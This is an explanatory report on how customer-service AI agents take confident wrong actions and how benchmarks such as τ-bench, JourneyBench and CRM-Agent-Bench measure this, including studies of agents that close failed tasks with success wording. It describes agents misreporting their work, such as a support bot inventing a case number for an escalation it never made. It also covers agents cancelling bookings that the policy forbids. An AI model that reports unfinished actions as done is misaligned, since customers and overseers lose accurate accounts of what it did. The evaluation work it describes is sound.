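# Confident wrong actions and accumulating errors in customer-service AI agents, and how to measure reliability

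## How a customer-service agent works and what a confident wrong action is

A customer-service agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more) that converses with a company's customers and can use software tools to read or change the company's records. Unlike older support chatbots, which could only answer questions, an agent can also issue a refund, cancel a booking or edit an account without an employee watching. Such agents are now ordinary products. In March, Meta (2026) launched a support assistant that answers questions on Facebook and Instagram and carries out a growing list of requests, such as resetting a password or changing a privacy setting. By the start of December, Amazon Web Services was selling agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

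Mistakes do more harm once an agent can act. A customer who gets a wrong answer may catch it before losing anything, but a seat the agent wrongly cancels can be on sale to somebody else a minute later. Measuring how often an agent makes such mistakes, and how many of them anyone would notice, requires knowing what the agent does at each step.

### The loop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that serve simulated customers of an invented shop and an invented airline. Its set-up is a convenient model of how these systems generally work. The agent starts with a list of the tools it may call and a policy, which is the company's written rules on what the agent may do and under what conditions. It then works in a loop.

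1. The agent reads everything so far: the policy, the conversation, and its own earlier tool calls with their results.
2. It writes either a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a request to a piece of software such as a database lookup or a refund function.
3. The customer answers the message, or the software carries out the call and returns a result (a booking record, say, or an error).
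4. The answer or result joins the text, and the agent begins again at step 1.

The loop ends when the customer has nothing more to ask or when the agent hands the case to an employee. A run is one complete attempt, with every message and tool call in order.

Let *h*ₜ be the whole record up to step *t*, *a*ₜ what the agent writes next, and *o*ₜ what comes back, so that *h*ₜ₊₁ = (*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ). The agent picks *a*ₜ at random from a probability distribution that depends on *h*ₜ, so the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on another. Each step adds to the record and removes nothing, so a misreading at step 2 is still there at step 7, where the agent may build on it.

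The agent sees only the results of its database calls, and the customer sees only the messages. Someone who reads "your refund is on its way" therefore cannot tell from the chat whether the agent called the refund function. The same model writes the message and the call as separate pieces of text, and nothing in the loop itself ensures that they match.

### Read actions and write actions

A read action is a tool call that only fetches information. A write action changes a record, moves money or otherwise alters the world. In the test that Yao and colleagues built, the airline agent has six tools that write and seven that do not, and the shop agent has seven that write and eight that do not. An agent that opens the wrong booking can then open the right one, provided it does not pass on what it read to the wrong person. Some mistaken write actions are also easy to undo, but many are not, and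 even a reversible one does damage until somebody notices it.

The software blocks some write actions that break the policy. In the same test, if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile, the booking tool returns an error and does not make the booking. Other rules exist only in the policy text. For example, the airline's baggage allowance depends on the passenger's membership status and cabin, but the agent has to work out how many bags the passenger must pay for and enter the number in the booking tool. The tool does not return an error if that number is wrong.

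In one of their airline conversations, the agent does this properly. A customer asks to change a flight. The agent opens the booking and finds a basic economy ticket. The policy doesn't allow changes to these tickets, and passengers can cancel them only within 24 hours of booking. The customer bought this one 21 hours ago, so the agent refuses the change and offers to cancel and rebook instead. The agent makes the write call only after the customer decides just to cancel.

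### A cancellation in eight tool calls

Suppose an airline customer with three bookings writes, "Please cancel my Denver flight and refund me." Three of the airline's rules apply. Passengers may cancel a standard fare at any time before departure for a $60 fee. They may cancel a basic fare only within 24 hours of buying it. Before cancelling anything, the agent must name the booking and the refund and get a yes from the customer. A good run contains six reads and two writes.

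| Call | Request to the software | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the customer | Read | Three bookings: A, B and C |
| 2 | Open booking A | Read | Denver, 12 June, standard fare, $420 |
| 3 | Open booking B | Read | Denver, 26 June, basic fare, $180, three weeks old |
| 4 | Open booking C | Read | Boston, 3 July, standard fare, $310 |
| 5 | Check the flight on booking A | Read | On schedule, not yet departed |
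| 6 | Work out the refund | Read | $420 − $60 = $360 |
| 7 | Cancel booking A | Write | Cancelled |
| 8 | Refund $360 | Write | Refund issued |

There are two Denver flights, so after call 4 the agent asks which one the customer means, and the customer picks the one on 12 June. After call 6, the agent states the booking and the $360 and waits for the customer to confirm.

The run can go wrong in at least three ways. First, the agent may skip the question, assume the customer means booking B, and cancel it. The policy forbids cancelling that fare, but if the cancellation tool does not check for this, it returns "Cancelled" just as it would for booking A, and the customer loses a seat on a flight they still meant to take.

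The agent might also cancel the right booking but refund the wrong amount. It might refund $420 because it left out the fee, or $180 because it copied the price from booking B. Both numbers look plausible and appear in the record of the run, so the error is hard to spot by eye.

The agent may also tell the customer that $360 is on its way when call 8 has failed or was never made. Testers call this a false success when the agent presents the whole failed task as complete. The customer has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive, perhaps a week later.

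### What makes a wrong action a confident one

A confident wrong action is a wrong write action, or a false statement that the agent has carried out a write action, where the agent skipped a check, question or handover that would have prevented the mistake.

The last part of that definition separates confident wrong actions from other bad results. Cancelling booking B without asking is a confident wrong action because one question would have settled the matter. If the agent asks and the customer names the wrong date by mistake, cancelling a flight the customer wanted is still a bad result, but the agent took reasonable care. The same is largely true when a booking record contains an error that none of the agent's tools could reveal. An agent may also skip the question and happen to cancel the right flight. This harms nobody, and a test that checks only the final database will pass it. Yao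 and colleagues acknowledge that their own scoring can reward an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit consent.

An agent that handed every case to an employee would never take a confident wrong action, but it would be useless because it would resolve no cases itself. Evaluators should therefore report how many cases an agent finishes properly alongside how many confident wrong actions it takes.

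"Confidence" in this definition refers to the agent's observable behaviour. A person can use the policy to check the record of a run, marking yes or no for whether the agent opened the booking before cancelling it, whether it asked, and whether it waited for the answer.

"Confident" also has a statistical sense, which is how likely the agent says an action is to be correct. Asked about a planned cancellation, for example, it might answer 0.9. A single figure like this is almost impossible to judge, so stated probabilities need a different kind of test, which checks over many runs whether about nine in ten of the actions given a 0.9 were right. An agent can also be confident in one sense but not the other. It might give only a 0.6 probability that booking B is the right one and cancel it anyway, or give 0.99 for booking A and still ask, because the policy requires it.

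An agent's tone is a poor guide to whether its answers or actions are right. It can state an invented company rule, in the words of PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), "with the confidence of a real policy". CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* describes a small example from 2026. The Australian company Who Gives A Crap emailed its subscribers about a price rise, and a typo in one customer's email gave the price as $69.50 for 24 rolls of toilet paper instead of 48. When the customer queried this, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong number and apologised for the "unclear messaging". It should have looked the price up again or passed the customer to a person. The company switched the agent off. The only harm here was a wrong answer, but an agent that repeats a doubtful figure when a customer disputes it could also enter that figure into a refund.

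### Wrong answers and wrong actions in practice

The most often cited incidents involve wrong answers rather than wrong actions. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a ruling by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes one. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but another page on the website ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied for the discount, and was refused. The chatbot changed no record and issued no refund. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of software the chatbot was, so the case is weak evidence about language models, whatever its importance in law.

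Another well-known example came in April 2025 from Cursor, a coding tool. Users who switched between devices were being logged out, and one of them wrote to customer support. The reply, signed "Sam", blamed a new login policy, and eWeek quotes it as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature". There was no such policy, and Sam was a bot. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. The cofounder Michael Truell apologised publicly for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was looking into a bug that logged people out, according to the same article. This too was a wrong answer rather than a wrong action, and Goldman notes that the bot was not an autonomous agent completing tasks.

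A June 2026 case at BMW Toronto came closer to an action. A customer wanted to sell his car back to the dealership, and a chatbot named Quinn offered him C$27,162.79, the amount he still owed on it. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that, after a human employee's miscommunication, the chatbot mistook the debt for the price the dealership was willing to pay. The real limit was about C$20,000. Refunding the price of the wrong booking is the same mistake, but Quinn could only make an offer and had moved no money when a salesperson stepped in.

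A real support bot also appears to have claimed an action it never took. In a case that the television station KIRO 7 reported in 2026, Daniel Fisk Bennett needed to change the name on his Facebook page and spent days trying to get help from the site's support bot. When he asked whether it was really escalating his case, the bot answered "I'm actually escalating it" and gave him a case number. When he later asked whether it had made up the ticket, it replied that it had generated a fake case ID and had not created a ticket. Opening a ticket is a write action, so if that reply is accurate, this case meets the full definition of a confident wrong action. The reply may be inaccurate, since it was generated text like the earlier promise and came in response to a leading question, and Meta did not answer the station's requests for comment. Still, Fisk Bennett's problem went unsolved for about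 a month, as one would expect if no ticket existed.

The best-documented wrong action of 2026 also happened at Meta. An AI tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts sent password-reset links to email addresses that didn't belong to those accounts, and outsiders used the links to take accounts over. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 17 April as the start date, 31 May as the date of discovery, and 20,225 people affected. The true number may be lower because, as SecurityWeek explains, Meta's count probably includes some owners who reset their own passwords.

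It is less clear whether the agent is to blame. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Meta says that the tool "functioned as intended" and that separate code, because of a bug, failed to compare the email address with the one on file. By that account, the language model behaved as it was supposed to. But sending the link was still the wrong action, and one check would have prevented it. I would not try to settle whether the agent is to blame by choosing a definition.

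Testing the model alone, with stand-in code that compared the addresses correctly, would not have revealed the missing check.

### What courts have decided about liability

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that a chatbot is part of the company's website, that the company is responsible for everything on the site, and that customers do not have to double-check one part of it against another. Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Business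 Law Today rightly notes that this small-claims ruling is "not a court decision", but reads it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools.

A German court reasoned similarly in June 2026, in a case about search summaries rather than customer service. It held Google liable for the contents of its AI-generated summaries. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court also rejected the defence that users can check for themselves.

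A Chinese ruling in a chatbot developer's favor is compatible with Moffatt. A general-purpose chatbot gave a user false information and promised him 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost at first instance. According to City News Service, the court reasoned that AI "cannot make legally recognized expressions of intent", so the chatbot's promise was not a binding offer. The claim in Moffatt rested instead on the airline's carelessness about information on its own service. A legal system could therefore reject a chatbot's promise and still hold the company liable for its carelessness.

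All three rulings concern statements rather than actions. The BMW offer could have led to a ruling on whether a chatbot can commit a company to a price, but the dealership honoured it after CBC News got in touch. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses an incident closer to a write action. A small British company's chatbot reportedly created a working-looking code for an 80% discount after a customer spent an hour persuading it, and the company cancelled the resulting order. The paper applies the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a company may have to honour a representative's deal if an outsider could reasonably believe the representative had the power to make it. The account of the incident comes from a social media post, and a customer who needed an hour to persuade the chatbot would have some difficulty showing that such a belief was reasonable.

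## Building test cases and answer keys that can be trusted

To measure how often an agent takes a confident wrong action, testers need many customer requests with known right outcomes. Trying these requests on a live booking system would cancel real flights, so testers build a small imitation company instead. Many model theirs on τ-bench, the test with the invented shop and airline.

### The parts of a test

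τ-bench has a mock database for its shop, with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and another for its airline, with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Each tool is a short program that always has the same effect on the same data, so two runs of the same task differ only in what the language models write.

A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees. In one example from Yao and colleagues, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers the one that saves her the most money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

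The last part is the answer key. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei Davis has to choose, and her instructions determine which she picks. The key lists one write action, which is the return of the bottle. It also lists two numbers that must appear in the agent's messages, 54.04 and 41.64.

Grading then takes two comparisons. The grader carries out the key's write actions on a fresh copy of the database and checks whether the result is identical to the database the agent left behind. It also searches the agent's messages for the required numbers. The grade is

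*r* = *r*_action × *r*_output,

where each factor is 1 if its comparison succeeds and 0 if it does not. The agent may look up whatever it likes and phrase its messages as it likes, but it gets no partial credit.

OpenRouter, which passes requests on to model providers, runs the airline tasks continually and describes some of the results in *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026). In one run, GPT-4o mini downgraded five bookings correctly but failed because it told the customer that this saved $14,965 instead of $23,553. In another, it cancelled a basic economy booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel and promised a $208 refund. The answer key for that task contains no write actions, so any change to the database fails the run. In a different attempt at the same task, the model refused to cancel the booking and passed.

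This kind of grading works only if each task has exactly one right outcome. If the instructions don't specify which card the customer wants to use, two correct runs can leave the database in different states. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with one model and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguities, but they still missed many.

### What the later versions added

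In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. τ²-bench, a 2025 successor, also lets the customer act on the system, which *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes as "dual-control". τ²-bench adds a new domain, technical support for a telecom company. For instance, an agent helping a customer whose phone has no signal may have to talk them through changing a setting and then find out whether they did it. The agent can therefore also be wrongly sure that the customer has made the change.

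Sierra, the company behind the whole family, released the third version, *τ³-Bench*, in March 2026. It adds an invented bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents, totaling about 195,000 tokens (word fragments). The agent has to search these documents, and some of the tools it needs appear only in them. To resolve a disputed payment, it may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, and some tasks take as many as 33 calls.

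The third version also tests agents by voice, with accents, background noise, bad connections and callers who interrupt. In Sierra's first results, voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. Text agents completed about 54% without extended reasoning and about 85% with it. Many voice runs failed at the identity check, because one misheard letter in a name or email address makes all the later steps fail.

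The fixes to individual tasks may be the addition that matters most to anyone reading the scores. EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, the documentation for a testing toolkit, reports more than 75 of them. Sierra credits many to outside audits, especially one by Amazon.

### Scores in late 2026

GPT-5.1, by then a year old, led OpenRouter's results on the airline tasks with 80.0% on 20 November 2026, followed by Qwen3.5 397B with 79.5%. The top 25 entries are within 3.5 percentage points of each other, and many of them vary by two or three points between runs. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which leading model is best, and OpenRouter runs the test mainly to find differences between providers that serve the same model. OpenRouter still sees room for improvement, since the best models fail one task in five. But when so many different models score nearly the same, some of the remaining failures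 may well come from the test.

Current figures for the shop tasks are less exact. Sierra wrote this spring that leading models "routinely break 80%" on the airline, shop and telecom tasks, but did not give a score for each.

The banking tasks are much harder, and scores on them have risen fast. GPT-5.2 led with 25.5% in March, and GPT-5.5 reached 37.4% in May. By the start of December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* had Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Artificial Analysis is independent of Sierra and can run the models differently, which could explain part of the rise. Even so, the leaders have passed the roughly 40% that the best agent reached in March when Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed.

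About half of the banking runs therefore still fail, even with the best models. Single-run success also overstates how reliable an agent is when it has to get the same request right every time. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all four runs on only 20.6% of the tasks.

### How a wrong answer key distorts the result

All of these scores depend on the answer key being right. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, checked the key for every airline and shop task by hand against the company policies. They corrected 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 18 of the 115 shop tasks, and released the result as τ-bench Verified. They also judged the customer's instructions too vague in 31 airline tasks and 53 shop tasks. In one task, the customer is told to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the key accepts only one.

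Two of their examples show what a faulty key does. In the shop, a customer wants to exchange an item for the cheapest version. The policy allows an exchange only for a different option of the same product, but the original key exchanges item 8069050545 for itself. An agent that follows the policy and picks the cheapest different option, item 3609437808, fails because its final database doesn't match the key's.

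In the airline example, a customer's flight was delayed. The policy allows a compensation certificate only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, and this customer wants neither. The agent should therefore check the facts and issue nothing. The original answer key instead has the agent look up the customer and send a $150 certificate, so an agent has to break the policy to pass.

Both faults make any count of confident wrong actions unreliable. The shop agent made a write call, did not hand the case over, and told the customer that the exchange was done. Because that run is marked as a fail, a tester will count it as a confident wrong action and probably as a false success too. The airline key distorts the count in two ways, because it also passes a run that contains a real confident wrong action.

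Stated confidence suffers in the same way. Let *s* be the agent's true success rate, *f* the share of tasks with a faulty key, and *w* the share of runs on those tasks that happen to match the faulty key. If the faulty tasks are otherwise typical, the measured success rate is

*m* = (1 − *f*)*s* + *fw*.

Suppose an agent reports 0.9 confidence on every task and is right nine times in ten. If a fifth of the answer keys reject the right outcome and no run matches those keys by accident, its measured accuracy will be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This perfectly calibrated agent will appear overconfident by 18 percentage points, and the tester may mistakenly make it more hesitant.

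Something similar appears in real results from Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard for agents, which reports the airline test both in full and without the 24 tasks that have known problems. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* reports that GPT-5.2 succeeded in 51.6% of runs on all 50 tasks, with a calibration score of 0.676 (higher is better). On the 26 clean tasks, Princeton HAL reports 67.7% and 0.810. If both pages use the same runs, GPT-5.2 succeeded in only about 34% of runs on the excluded tasks. Some of those tasks may be harder, so the bad answer keys may not explain the whole difference.

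Cuadron and colleagues give a more direct comparison, because they ran the same models on the original and the corrected versions of the tasks.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

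GPT-5 went from last place to first on the airline tasks. A company choosing among these three models by their original scores would have picked the wrong one, at least for this kind of work. The corrected version also has clearer customer instructions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the answer keys.

Not every correction changes a grade. One correction to the shop tasks only removes an arithmetic call from the answer key, and another replaces one lookup tool with another. None of these calls changes the database, so a check of its final state would have given the same result before and after the corrections. The count of 24 airline tasks is therefore best read as the number that needed repair, which may be larger than the number that failed a correct agent. The jump in GPT-5's score suggests that many of them did fail a correct agent.

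### Validating the grader

A tester can catch many faults before any agent takes the test. The procedure below comes from Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, who put every generated task through it:

1. Grade a run in which the agent does nothing. It must fail.
2. Grade the reference solution. It must pass.
3. Take the reference solution and spoil the evidence for one check at a time. Each spoiled version must fail.

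Step 1 catches a grader that passes everything, and step 2 catches one that fails everything. Step 3 is the most useful because it shows whether each individual check has any effect. The trial runs for the Denver flight cancellation in the previous section could look like this.

| Trial run | Required grade | Grade from a final-state check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | Fail | Fail |
| Asks, cancels booking A, refunds $360 | Pass | Pass |
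| Same, but cancels booking B | Fail | Fail |
| Same, but refunds $420 | Fail | Fail |
| Same, but never asks the customer to confirm | Fail | Pass |

The last line exposes a gap, and the tester now knows to add a check for the customer's yes.

Step 1 works poorly for requests that the agent should refuse. The correct final database for these tasks is the unchanged one, so an agent that does nothing passes. OpenRouter points out that an agent that stonewalled every customer, or immediately handed every case to a person, would get full marks on them. The corrected certificate task still has this problem. Its new key no longer penalizes a correct refusal, but an agent passes whether it refused based on the booking record or did no work at all. A sound test would also require the agent to look up the record and explain the refusal to the customer. Failing that, results for refusal tasks should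 at least be reported separately.

A more serious limit is that the procedure tests the grader against the key but assumes the key is correct. The shop's identical-item exchange would pass despite its faulty key, because doing nothing fails, the faulty reference passes, and a spoiled copy of that reference fails. Only somebody who compares the key with the policy will notice the mistake. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had five contact-centre employees review each of ten machine-written procedures, and kept a procedure only if all five approved its logic, wording and difficulty. Only four passed, but reviewing ten drafts is still far quicker than writing procedures by hand.

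It also helps to have an agent try each task before including it. Wan and colleagues admit a task only if a fairly weak model solves it in at least three of ten attempts. They also forbid requirements that an agent cannot discover. Such requirements can reward reckless guessing, which a reliability test should catch. For example, if a tool needs an undocumented code, a careful agent that stops and reports that it is stuck fails the task, while a reckless one that guesses the code sometimes passes.

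Finally, someone should try to make the finished grader fail. A reviewer working with Wan and colleagues looked for correct solutions that the grader would reject and wrong answers that it would accept, and found six faults that all the automatic checks had missed. All six were programming errors, not design flaws. Only one reviewer made this check, and only once, so there may be more faults.

### Errors by the simulated customer

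A model that plays the customer makes mistakes too. Balaji and colleagues observed that it can invent details that aren't in its instructions or end the conversation too early. OpenRouter adds that it can leak its hidden instructions to the agent, or keep a stuck agent going until the run hits the 200-step limit and scores zero.

Estimates of how often the simulated customer makes mistakes vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed airline runs for each of four ways of prompting the customer and blamed the customer for 2% to 4% of the failures. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that can ask their user for help, reports 4 wrong replies out of 312, or 1.3%. *UserProxyBench* found that the simulated customer had broken its instructions in nearly a quarter of *successful* τ-bench runs.

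Part of the gap arises because error rates are lower per reply than per conversation. If 1.3% of replies are wrong and a conversation has ten of them, about 12% of conversations contain at least one wrong reply, assuming the errors are independent. The standards also differ. *AppWorld-UL* checked whether a human would have answered similarly, while *UserProxyBench* checked whether the customer followed its instructions. More importantly, the researchers read different sets of runs. Yao and colleagues read only failures, where a bad customer has made the agent look worse. A customer can also make the agent look better, for example by volunteering the booking number that the agent should have asked for, but reading only failures misses this. Throwing out only the failed runs with a faulty customer would therefore inflate the score, so testers should check both passes and failures.

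Even a simulator that follows its instructions isn't much like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators were more uniform and more cooperative, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when something went wrong. These differences could increase or decrease the number of confident wrong actions in a test. An agent has an easier time with a customer who supplies every detail, but it loses a safeguard if the customer agrees to everything, because a real person might have stopped the wrong cancellation by saying "no, the other one".

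The results of *Lost in Simulation* (2026) are consistent with this mixed effect. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria worked through the τ-bench retail tasks, and comparison with their results showed that simulated customers understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Speakers of African American Vernacular English also had consistently lower success rates than speakers of Standard American English, a difference that a test with uniform simulated customers will miss.

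The choice of simulator also affects the score. In *Lost in Simulation*, changing the model that plays the customer changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. In *AppWorld-UL*, the same agent solved 39.2% of tasks when GPT-4.1 played the user and 44.5% when GPT-5 did. Anyone comparing two agents has to use the same version of the same simulator for both, and should distrust a lead of a few points between scores from different laboratories. Supporting a claim about real customers requires testing the agent with some of them.

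### Grading the order of steps

An agent that approves a loan without assessing the risk still gets full marks on a final-state check if the loan should be approved. Two newer tests are meant to close this gap by also grading the agent's steps.

JourneyBench, which Balaji and colleagues built at the contact-centre company Observe.AI, writes each procedure as a graph. Every node is a task such as "verify identity", and the result of one task determines which comes next. A path through the graph yields the exact list of tool calls that a good run should contain. If any call is missing, extra or out of order, the conversation scores zero. Otherwise its score is the share of correct parameter values:

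score = (number of correct parameters) / (number of expected parameters).

The test covers 703 conversations in online retail, loans and telecoms. In some, a detail that the procedure needs is missing, and the agent should stop. These cases come close to measuring confident wrong actions directly. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 0.871 when it had all the information and 0.309 when something was missing, because it often carried on anyway. When separate software showed it one step of the procedure at a time, its score on the cases with missing information rose to 0.530.

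Exact matching, however, gives an agent no credit if it makes one extra harmless lookup, but deducts little for a wrong value. A run that makes all the right calls and gets seven of their eight parameters right scores 0.875, even if the wrong one is the refund amount. A test of whether an agent can be trusted with money should penalize the wrong refund more than the extra lookup.

Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, take a more selective approach. Their test, built at the software company Salesforce and published on 2 December, contains 555 tasks in nine areas of business. Each task comes with its own set of checks, which can cover the calls the agent must make, their arguments, their order, the content of its replies, the final records, and things it must not do or touch. Only 164 tasks prescribe an order. A run succeeds only if it passes every check that its task declares:

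*Y* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ,

with each *c* equal to 0 or 1. A correct ending cannot make up for a forbidden step on the way, and even an attempt that the software blocked counts as a violation.

One of their runs shows why a test needs several kinds of check. A customer bought something for $15.50, and the agent processed the checkout twice. Its reply was fine, and it had made the required calls in the right order. The duplicate showed up only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. Across the sixteen systems in the main comparison, 650 runs gave an acceptable reply but failed overall.

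The systems passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of all tasks, with Gemini 3.8 Flash passing the most. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average pass rate of 56.4%, about 21 points below the next hardest. The results also support the concern about agents that pass by holding back. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, 91.2% of runs broke none of them, but only 66.8% also did the rest of the job.

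The three designs would treat some faults in the Denver cancellation very differently.

| What the agent does | τ-bench | JourneyBench | CRM-Agent-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a harmless lookup | Pass | Zero | Pass, unless the task demands an exact sequence |
| Cancels without opening the booking first | Pass | Zero | Fail, if the task declares that step |
| Refunds $420 instead of $360 | Fail | Most of the marks | Fail, if the task checks the amount |
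| Cancels without asking the customer | Pass | Full marks | Depends on the checks for that task |

The last row is hard to grade in JourneyBench, because a question to the customer is a message, not a tool call, and so never appears in the sequence that the grader compares. CRM-Agent-Bench can look for such a question in the agent's replies, but only if the task writer thought of it. For an agent that moves money, CRM-Agent-Bench's design is the best starting point of the three, because it requires a set order only where the policy does and lets no correct step offset a wrong write action.

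## Checking the agent's claims and steps against the records

A final-state check doesn't cover most of what the agent told the customer or nearly any of the steps it took. In the Denver cancellation, an agent that cancels booking B by mistake fails the check whether it notices and hands the case to an employee or tells the customer that everything is settled. Among passing runs, an agent that guessed correctly gets the same grade as one that worked carefully.

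The record of the run is usually enough to tell these cases apart. A tester can compare the agent's statements with its tool calls and the database, which matters most in failed runs. The tester can also review the steps in runs that passed.

### How often agents report a failed task as done

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false successes in 9,876 τ²-bench runs from Sierra's public leaderboard by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent's last message presented the task as complete. In the table, an "honest failure" is a failed run in which the agent admitted it could not finish or was still asking for permission to go ahead.

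| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear | False successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | about 10% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% | 6% |

The overall rate is 6%, but it varies widely between domains. In the airline and the shop, about one simulated customer in ten was told that a failed task was done. The rate is lower in telecom, where the customer can also act on the system and see whether the phone works, which may make a false claim harder to sustain. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since there are only 15 telecom cases and the domains differ in other ways. Advani's method of sorting the messages suits refunds and bookings better than phone repairs, but this cannot explain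 much of the gap, because messages that match none of the expected phrases go into the unclear group, which is about the same size in telecom as elsewhere.

The share of failures presented as successes varies even more between models than between domains. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. These are shares of failed runs, so a model that seldom fails can have a high share and still mislead few customers. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but this did not prevent false successes. In those that Advani inspected, the model reasoned that the change should have worked but did not look up whether it had.

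Newer models may make this mistake less often. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents end each message to the customer with a tag for the current stage of the task, and compared the tags with the state of the τ²-bench system. In telecom, GPT-6 Astra tagged every checkpoint on a half-done task correctly once the researchers stripped a formatting wrapper from its replies. It tagged finished tasks as finished only 48% of the time, so it erred toward caution. Among five deployments that did worst in the middle of a task, 10% to 18% of the wrong tags at that stage claimed the task was complete. But a tag is only indirect evidence of what an agent tells a customer in words. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of agents that must follow a long company handbook, nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the rules, often citing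 the sections it had broken.

### What the false-success label counts

Advani sorted the failed runs with two lists of text patterns. One list contains completion phrases such as "successfully", "has been", "all set" and "refund of $" followed by a number. The other contains signs of failure or handover, such as "I cannot", "unable to process" and "shall I proceed". A failed run is classed as a false success if its last message matches only the completion list, an honest failure if it matches only the failure list, and unclear if it matches both or neither.

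A person then read 200 of the failed runs and agreed with the patterns on 91.5% of them, so the patterns sort closing messages well. But both the person and the patterns were classifying how the agent closed the conversation, which doesn't establish whether the action in the message took place. The Denver case shows the difference between classifying the message and checking the action.

| What the agent did | Last message | Is the message true? | Label |
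|---|---|---|---|
| Never called the refund tool | "Your refund of $360 has been processed" | No | False success |
| Cancelled booking B instead of A | "Booking B has been cancelled" | Yes | False success |
| Cancelled A but refunded $420 | "Your refund of $420 has been processed" | Yes | False success |
| Cancelled nothing | "I cannot cancel this booking" | Depends on the policy | Honest failure |

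The label therefore does not distinguish an action the agent claimed but never took from a wrong action it reported truthfully. It also matches any message containing "has been", so "your flight has been delayed" counts as a completion phrase. A correct run that fails because of a faulty answer key can also count as a false success. The 616 are best read as failed tasks that the agent ended with wording that suggests success, and many may contain no false statements.

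The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Software that compares each claim with the log would catch the missing refund but would find nothing wrong with the truthful message about booking B, which calls for a question to the customer before the cancellation. To separate the two, a tester can:

1. List every statement in which the agent says it changed something, with the record and the amount.
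2. Look for an earlier write call that matches the statement and that the software accepted.
3. Compare the accepted call with the answer key.

A claim with no match at step 2 is false. If a claim passes step 2 but fails step 3, the agent accurately reported what it did, but the action was wrong. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) describes a similar check for shopping agents. Software reconstructs the customer's cart after every change by reapplying the successful tool results in sequence, and a language model is used only for questions of meaning or quality that the records cannot settle.

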